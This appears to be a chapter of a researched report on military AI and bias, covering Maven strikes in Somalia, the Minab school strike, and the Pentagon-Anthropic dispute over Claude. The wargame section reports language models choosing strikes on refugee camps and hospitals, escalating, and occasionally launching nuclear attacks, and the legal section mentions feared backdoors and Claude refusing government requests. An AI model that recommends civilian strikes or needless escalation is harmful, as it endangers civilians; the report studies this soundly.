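Even a detailed accuracy test would not show what happens to civilians once a military uses a system. Shabibi (2026) tried to find out for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven's computer vision reached an airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the alleged American strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before and after that. The first three rows of the table are from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation,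 *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven may have contributed to those 35 deaths, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster, but even perfect training data would not have prevented deaths caused by that speed.

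The remaining increase, from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about nine) to one in five of the later ones (about 31), is weak evidence. With numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

American policy also changed around the same time. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, news broke in March 2017 that President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". The military could previously target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if it judged them a threat to the United States, but now it could kill anyone it deemed a member. Shabibi adds that lower-ranking officers could approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

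The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already mixes two policies. Starting the comparison in March 2017 would be fairer, though it would leave even fewer strikes to compare. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson as saying the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI.

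The two sides also disagree about the number of casualties. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. When asked about the new study, Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they also don't show that Maven increased the harm from each strike.

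Somalia is also an unlikely place to find harm from unrepresentative training data. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article, that Maven's models first learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The models may still have made many mistakes there.

Shabibi's account of one strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the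 results of a second review.

On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the fatal mistake was judging the people inside to be hostile. More training images of Syrian vehicles would have made the detector better at finding vehicles, but would not have shown who was in them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during morning lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved the children to a prayer room and began calling parents, and the second missile hit that room.

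Sources disagree on how many people died and on whether two or three missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156 (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Just Security reported at least 165 deaths, Lawfare reported at least 175, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

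The United States almost certainly fired the Tomahawks. It is the only country in the war known to have them, and in May the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, acknowledged that the military's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

The missiles also seem to have hit what they were aimed at. The UN mission rejected the possibility that the United States had hit the school by accident while attacking the naval base next door (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). This supports the explanation American officials gave privately, that the target list was wrong, which would make the strike a data error rather than a guidance fault or a stray missile.

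### How the old entry survived

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, it was fenced off, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The walls were painted blue and pink, and it had a sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the American military with target data, still listed the building as part of the base in 2026. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that entry to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current intelligence.

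An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Congress's auditors had already flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and some of the target data the US used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Just Security notes that the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after reportedly relying on an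 outdated map.

Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the school had been separate from the base for about three years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an analysis of satellite images that dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. If these dates are right, even the old images should have shown signs of the change to anyone who examined them closely and was willing to doubt the label.

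The system that held the wrong label may also have warned some staff that the information was old. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. They said that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

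The military employs specialists to catch such mistakes. They did not assess the school before the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions that affected the team's role. Target vetting, an optional further check, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way.

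### People, software or both?

Early accounts mostly blamed people. Officials told the New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and called it "human error in wartime". A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made the same case in the news outlet Semafor, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. These sources said the compound had probably been on a list of targets that the US had compiled over decades. The military was mostly using AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a fixed site it already knew about.

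Albergotti's sources also said that reviewers should have caught the error. People check that each target is legitimate in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images taken at different times. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

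In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

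The two accounts agree that the information about the school was wrong before any software recommended it as a target. Semafor's sources explain why the entry was wrong, and Bloomberg's help explain why nobody questioned it. Both accounts could be right if Maven recommended a site that had been on an older list for years.

The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts are harder to reconcile on how much AI mattered. Semafor's sources spoke within three weeks of the strike, and some knew only parts of the campaign or were describing normal procedure. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the review and had six more months of evidence, so their account probably deserves more weight on this point. But they are also anonymous, and officials who approved the target might prefer to blame software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* also gives AI a role, citing a preliminary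 Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, and Bloomberg's account doesn't contradict it. However, a person who makes the final decision can still rely on a recommendation that nobody has checked.

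### Would better training data have helped?

The school was recorded as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and it stood next to a real one. A model that ranked possible targets would have recommended the school even if it assessed every record correctly. Flawless training data would not have prevented this, because the error was in the operational data.

Just Security's analysis suggests possible faults in both training data and operational data. It warns that machine-learning systems trained on historical data can reproduce historical errors. It also suggests that Maven may have taken in the agency's old target codes without verifying them and "laundered" the mistake into the list of strikes with "a false aura of analytical confidence". The second possibility fits the reported facts about Minab much better. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a model misjudged the school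 because of its training data.

Software could still have made the disaster more likely by increasing the number of targets and reducing the time to review each one. Suppose one site in 500 in a target database has become civilian without anyone updating its entry, and that reviewers catch 90% of these errors when they have plenty of time but only 50% when they are rushed.

| | Outdated entries on the list | Expected mistaken strikes |
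|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, careful review | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 targets, rushed review | 2 | 1 |

The list is ten times as long, but the expected number of mistaken strikes is 50 times as high, even though the database is no worse than before and the model may have no bias at all. The rates are invented, but the numbers of targets are realistic. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

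A different kind of AI might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Albergotti's argument that AI would probably have noticed the school is reasonable for a system that searches the internet or compares recent satellite images, but it doesn't apply to one that mainly ranks what is already in the database.

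Training data would matter for such a checking system, which might miss a walled Iranian school if it had learned mostly from Western ones. If developers used entries from an outdated target database to label satellite images, a future model could also learn that a building with a playground is a naval facility. No one has reported this happening with the Minab entry.

### After the strike

The Pentagon began a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it had not published the results by October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the account of what happened inside Central Command depends on anonymous sources.

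Legal assessments have focused on the failure to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the US did not take all the feasible precautions to protect civilians that international humanitarian law requires. Just Security agrees that this failure would itself be a violation, but doubts that an honest mistake would meet the threshold for a war crime. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

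Lawfare argues that the real problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. New software would not quickly replace the missing staff, and a faster system gives those who remain more targets to check.

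The Pentagon has kept expanding its use of AI. After the Los Angeles Times report, it announced an initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also gave the Maven Smart System long-term status and more secure funding while the Minab investigation was still open. Foreign Policy In Focus objects that no equally clear public rule requires the military to slow down after a strike that kills many civilians. Connecting the databases would address the reported fault more directly than retraining Maven's models, if someone acts on the resulting warnings.

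## Do language models used for military advice carry biases from their training?

Most of the systems described so far learned one task from labelled examples. Language models learn from an enormous amount of general writing, and developers then train them further to give the kinds of answers people want. "Biased data" can therefore mean biased text or biased judgments about answers. Tests show that language models have leanings on war and foreign policy that differ from model to model. It is much less clear which part of training produced these leanings. That uncertainty also matters in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude helped to rank targets in Iran.

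### Prediction, then tuning

The first stage, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. The program takes a passage, gives every possible next word a probability, and adjusts its numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. Its loss on each word is

loss = −log(probability given to the actual next word)

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 similar passages about a government that finds foreign troops on its border. The government responds with force in 60 of them and opens talks in 40. If nothing else distinguishes the passages, the model minimizes its average loss by giving force a probability of 60%. Real governments may choose talks far more often than the text suggests, because people rarely write books about border incidents that end quietly.

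A pretrained model only continues text. If an officer asks it for advice, it may reply with three more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Developers therefore tune it, first on examples of good answers and then usually with a reward model trained on people's comparisons, as in the experiment with the word "AI". A common version of this method also penalises the chatbot for straying too far from its pretrained behaviour. With two possible answers, the ideal compromise is

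odds after tuning = odds before tuning × preference factor

The factor is 1 if the reward model scores the two answers equally, and it changes exponentially with the difference between their scores. In the border example, the odds of force start at 60 to 40. If the people comparing answers prefer diplomacy strongly enough to make the factor one sixth, the odds fall to 10 to 40, and the model recommends force 20% of the time.

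Either stage can introduce a bias. In the earlier experiments with partisan tweets and the word "AI", it came in after pretraining.

### Civilian targets in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets by putting three commercial models in charge of simulated countries in an air war. Each simulation had six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and air strikes. The next turn began with a summary of every country's actions.

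Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 with each model. Ten of each model's runs were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The starting crisis was otherwise identical.

Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, such as an airbase. Five were on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station or railway station. These may or may not be lawful to attack. The last five were on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian objects, so Drinkall treated any strike on these five as crossing a red line.

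To measure tolerance for civilian harm, Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of casualties, averaged from three real attacks in the past ten years. The numbers ran from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential city.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian target struck | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
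| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, but these strikes were a small share of their actions. Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions per simulation, and Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of that. An officer would probably notice a proposal to bomb a refugee camp, but might more easily approve one to hit a power station, and the models made far more proposals of that kind.

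Llama was the most likely of the three models to strike civilian targets. GPT-4o's odds of striking at least one in a simulation were about a quarter of Llama's, and Gemini's were about a tenth. In the number of civilian strikes, the only statistically significant difference was between Gemini and Llama. The models did not differ detectably in how often they chose dual-use targets.

Averaged across the models, expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five. The five dual-use targets average 14 on this measure, so one strike on a residential city counts for as much as 16 strikes on dual-use targets. Much of the rise could therefore come from a few additional strikes on civilian targets, which the models also chose more often in later turns.

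The region made little difference to attacks on civilian targets but some difference to attacks on dual-use targets. Gemini struck 1.82 times as many dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. Llama struck 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. One explanation that doesn't involve bias is that a crisis at sea offers fewer bridges and railway stations worth hitting. The other regional differences in dual-use strikes were not significant once Drinkall corrected for the number of comparisons, but ten runs per model in each region would reveal only large differences. Because the countries were unnamed, the experiment also could not detect bias against any real country.

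Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged violence, since half of the actions were strikes. The scenarios included no random events or faulty intelligence. No people played them, so nobody knows whether human officers would have done better. The models were the public versions, and a military may use one with further training. Scale AI, for example, tuned a Llama model for military planning and sells it as Defense Llama. Developers have since replaced all three models.

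The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what a fielded system would recommend today. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they were all given the same scenarios and list of actions. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing between models is in effect choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

### Country names and escalation

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario offered two or three responses. Some escalation scenarios, for example, let a country avoid escalating, threaten force or use it. The scenarios first used an anonymous "Actor A" and "Actor B". A test for bias towards particular countries has to name them, so the researchers then substituted real countries where they fitted, which produced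 66,473 questions.

Of the seven models asked these questions, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. All seven showed some bias linked to countries. They often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

Swapping the country names is a good way to isolate their effect, but different advice for different countries is not always a mistake. The United States has bases and allies in more places than Russia does, so a sensible adviser might suggest intervention to it more often. Jensen and colleagues accept that such questions often have no objectively correct answer, and they present their results as a description of the models' preferences. Those preferences could still mislead a planner. If an American officer asks what China is likely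 to do, a model that tends to recommend restraint for China may underestimate the chance of an attack.

Outsiders can't fully check the result because the researchers are keeping the full set of questions private so that future models aren't trained on it. The paper recommends tuning models to fit an institution's objectives, and several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells tuned models to the Pentagon. That is a reason to read the recommendation with some care, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

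Worries about escalation go back to older models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes the simulations on which Drinkall's were later based. Most models did little to calm a crisis, even when the starting scenario was neutral, whereas people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. Other early results were mixed. Jensen and colleagues cite one wargame study in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation, and another in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the recommended action.

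Newer models have not clearly lost the tendency to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Even under acute pressure, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends this testing to decisions about proliferation and arms control.

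A model that plays a leader in a nuclear crisis may partly be imitating how people write about nuclear crises. An officer who asks the same model for a staff assessment might get more cautious advice. A wargame is therefore weaker evidence about a model's advice than about what the model might do if allowed to act for a government.

### Which stage caused the bias?

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* suggests that its results could come from a bias in the research literature. Scholars of international relations mostly study how countries escalate and write much less about how they de-escalate, and a model trained on this literature may have learned the same emphasis. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

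The hypothesis is that the bias comes from pretraining, but tuning could have the same effect. The people who compare answers during tuning may prefer a decisive plan to advice to wait, because the plan looks more helpful. Nobody can tell these explanations apart by testing only the finished model. If three models each recommended a strike in 60% of crises, for example, that rate could result from pretraining in one model and tuning in another.

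| | After pretraining | Effect of tuning on the odds | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | None | 60% |
| Model 2 | 20% | Multiplied by 6 | 60% |
| Model 3 | 90% | Divided by 6 | 60% |

All three models would get the same score on a benchmark, but they need different remedies. Undoing the tuning would lower Model 2 to 20%, raise Model 3 to 90%, and leave Model 1 unchanged.

The stages of training can also combine. For example, a model may have been trained on more detailed writing about military operations than about mediation, so its plans for strikes are better written than its plans for talks. The people comparing answers might then choose the strike plans for their quality, and tuning on those choices would strengthen the bias even though none of these people favoured war. The word "AI" spread in this way in the earlier experiment.

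The simplest way to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning is to give a model the same scenarios before and after tuning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* includes such a comparison, in which the pretrained version of GPT-4 chose the most severe actions more often than the tuned models did. This suggests that tuning had made GPT-4 less violent. But a pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, and it may continue a prompt about a nuclear standoff as if it were writing a thriller.

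A stronger experiment would change one training stage at a time, as the studies of engineers and chest X-rays changed only the data. Researchers could tune copies of one pretrained model on different sets of comparisons, all written in the same format. To test the hypothesis about scholarship, they could pretrain small models with and without the literature on escalation and then tune them identically. The results might not carry over to leading models, but pretraining one of those twice would cost far too much.

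### Tuning and "model objectivity"

Jensen and colleagues see tuning as a way to correct a model's biases. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), sees one kind of tuning as the problem. In the department's AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that "interferes with their ability to provide objectively truthful responses". He linked such tuning to diversity programmes and "social ideology". The department's Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models.

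This worry is partly reasonable. If the people who compare a model's answers mark down unwelcome facts, the model will learn to leave out facts that a commander needs to hear. But Hegseth's concern covers only one of the two stages of training. The strategy also lists data from two decades of military and intelligence operations among America's advantages, without mentioning that such records can be skewed.

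Mark Dalton, a technology policy director quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, agreed that military AI must get its facts right but called the 90-day deadline unrealistic. Dalton asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

Some questions, such as the range of a missile, have fairly clear factual answers. Officials can also check whether a model's forecasts, of troop movements for example, are well calibrated. This indirectly tests its judgments about intentions, although wars are too rare to provide many cases. Recommendations are harder to check, since two models could agree on the chance of an attack and still disagree about whether to strike first because they weigh the possible deaths differently. No benchmark can score that disagreement until somebody decides which values the adviser should have.

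The strategy's critics also doubt that officials will apply the standard evenly. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that on the day the Pentagon announced the strategy, Hegseth said its networks would offer Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The article describes Grok as known for a partisan slant.

If the Chief Digital and AI Office has finished the objectivity benchmarks, it does not seem to have publicised them. The nearest public step came from the Defense Innovation Unit, another part of the Pentagon. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that the unit was looking for an "evaluation harness" called Mystic Depot, which would test new models against defined benchmarks as companies release them. According to ExecutiveGov, those benchmarks should have clear scoring criteria, be valid and reliable, and use open models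 as a baseline. These requirements are sensible for any test, but they do not answer Dalton's question.

### The argument over Claude's constitution

Officials used similar reasoning in their dispute with Anthropic, although it began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems.

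The officials' other target was Claude's constitution. Lawfare cites Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's main authors, who defines an AI constitution as an account of the values and conduct that developers want a model to have. Developers train the model on it directly, so it is part of the tuning stage. An early version from 2023 drew on sources such as the UN's Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 is 79 pages long.

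Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, accused Anthropic of using Claude's constitution to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". In a March television interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he objected to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he also warned that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour, presumably because contractors might use Claude in their work. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that he also worried a rogue developer could "poison the model".

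In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that language models can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data". Anthropic also sees training as a safeguard, and tunes Claude partly to reduce that risk. But it argued that training and testing had not made Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

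Michael and Anthropic therefore agree that training shapes what Claude writes, but disagree about which training distorts it. Michael sees the constitution as adding a bias to a model that would otherwise serve its buyer, while Anthropic sees tuning as helping to correct errors already in the text Claude learned from. Either could be true of a particular model, just as tuning tripled one hypothetical model's rate of recommending strikes and cut another's by a third.

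Michael's objection is also hard to limit to Anthropic. Lawfare also counts OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, as a constitution, and the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI while it was breaking with Anthropic. A model tuned to be "objective" would have learned somebody's idea of objectivity. A buyer can reasonably prefer to choose the values itself rather than accept a supplier's choice, but someone has to tune a chatbot to make it usable.

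In a memo of 2 March, Michael gave a more technical reason for the ban, warning that Claude was a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Changing Claude's behaviour would require a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. In August the judge ruled for Anthropic, noting that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would miss a hidden bias.

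This reply works better against backdoors than against biases. A model that cannot change after delivery keeps any bias it arrived with, and testers will find that bias only if they ask the right questions.

A month later, a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one in a separate case. The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary". The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) cited occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It concluded that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and pointed to its victory in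 California. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

The refusals are evidence that training can limit what a government user gets. The California ruling describes some from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one built for national-security work. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. A user can see a refusal and complain or try another model, but a skewed estimate of an adversary's intentions would look like any other answer. To find out whether the constitution skews such estimates, someone would have to tune two copies of the same pretrained model, one with the constitution and one without, and compare their forecasts with what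 happened.

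## What do current reviews of military AI require on bias?

No treaty on the conduct of war mentions bias, and the rules for approving new military systems give reviewers few standards for assessing it. The main American rule requires the Pentagon to minimise "unintended bias" in autonomous weapons, but it does not define bias or state how much is acceptable. The rule mostly does not cover software that only recommends targets to people, such as the Maven Smart System.

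Lawyers may check whether using a new system would be lawful, engineers may test whether it works, and senior officials may decide whether to approve it.

| Check | When it happens | Does it cover decision-support software? | Must anyone examine the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review under Article 36 | Before a state adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Depends on how widely the state reads those words | Not expressly |
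| US testing and evaluation | During development, before fielding and after changes | Only if it is part of a weapon system | Data sources must be open to audit, but no audit is prescribed |
| US senior review | Before formal development and again before fielding | No | Only through general principles on AI |

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not prescribe a procedure or mention data. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require a legal review of new weapons.

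A program that ranks targets destroys nothing by itself, so a state could decide that it isn't a weapon and needs no review. The program can still change how a force chooses what to attack, which is a reason to call it a means or method of warfare.

In its August 2025 legal analysis, SIPRI proposes that weapons reviews check whether a system's data represent the place where the military will use it. It also suggests that reviewers could test whether the outputs discriminate between demographic groups. SIPRI leaves open which measures against bias the law requires and which are only good practice.

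Reviewers may also be unable to see the data if a private company trained the model. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many governments would insist on this.

### How bias could breach the law of war

A legal reviewer has to ask which duties a biased system might cause a military to breach. SIPRI concentrates on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

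Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Bias threatens it through the target profile, the set of features a system uses to recognise a target. Some experts think that very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each person or object in context. Others reply that the law gives armed forces broad discretion over their profiles. According to SIPRI, a criterion falls outside this discretion if it is unreasonable and its errors are systematic and foreseeable. On that view, a military that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of a fighter is in a much weaker legal position once it knows that migrant workers use them too.

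Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose software uses phone signals to estimate that four civilians are near an ammunition store. There are actually twelve, but the software misses eight because they have no phone. A commander might accept four expected deaths but not twelve. The legal test is what the commander could reasonably have foreseen at the time, so an honest underestimate is not automatically a violation.

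The duty to take precautions includes doing everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm. It is probably the easiest of the three duties to breach through biased data, because nobody has to prove that the harm was intended. SIPRI argues that negligence may be enough, and that the duty arguably extends to a system's design. Developers who took their data only from Western media, for example, might already have breached it. Omitting part of the population from the data used to estimate civilian harm would also breach it, so in the phone example the people who built or bought the software may be at fault.

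The same reasoning applies to staff who act on a decision-support system's flawed recommendation without considering that it might be biased and without checking the target. SIPRI would treat this as a breach of the duty to take precautions rather than of the principle of distinction. States still disagree about how much care the law requires, and SIPRI asks them to clarify whether verification must include deliberate checks for bias.

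A test that reveals bias makes later errors foreseeable, so a military might prefer not to know. But if failing to look for bias is itself negligent, avoiding the test offers little legal protection. The incentive to test therefore depends largely on how much a state must look for, and existing rules leave most of that to the state.

### Does the ban on discrimination cover targeting?

The law of war also has a rule against "adverse distinction", which is the closest it comes to a rule on bias. The rule forbids unfavourable treatment based on race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. It clearly protects people in the power of a party to the war, such as prisoners. It also covers indirect discrimination. A camp that serves every prisoner the same meal may breach the rule if some prisoners' religion forbids them to eat it.

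SIPRI finds it unsettled whether the rule also protects people whom a military might attack. Some states and legal experts say it does, but most states have not addressed the question.

The answer could matter for a program like the one in the earlier example of rare fighters, which wrongly flagged a minority's civilians far more often than everyone else's. Lawyers borrow a four-part test from human rights law to decide whether a distinction is arbitrary:

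- It treats some people unfavourably.
- Other people in a relevantly similar situation are treated better.
- The difference is based on a characteristic such as race, age or gender.
- It has no objective and reasonable justification.

Strikes based on the program's flags would probably meet the first two conditions. The third could be met even if the program never received anyone's ethnicity, provided the rule covers indirect discrimination in targeting as it does in prison camps. The military would then have to justify the disparity, and showing that poor training data caused it would hardly do that.

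If the rule does not cover targeting, the difference in error rates between the groups is not unlawful in itself. SIPRI argues that states would still have to prevent discriminatory effects, because they must take constant care to spare civilians. That duty protects the minority's civilians, but it gives a reviewer a less direct reason to compare the error rate for them with the rate for everyone else.

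### Directive 3000.09 and "unintended bias"

The most detailed American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. On bias, the directive repeats one of the five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020: the department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".

The directive does not define "bias" in its glossary, name groups to compare, or set a maximum error rate. A programme office could satisfy the clause by adding more varied pictures to a detector's training data, even if nobody measured whether the detector improved. The directive leaves other officials, chiefly the Chief Digital and AI Office, to turn the principles into requirements that engineers can test.

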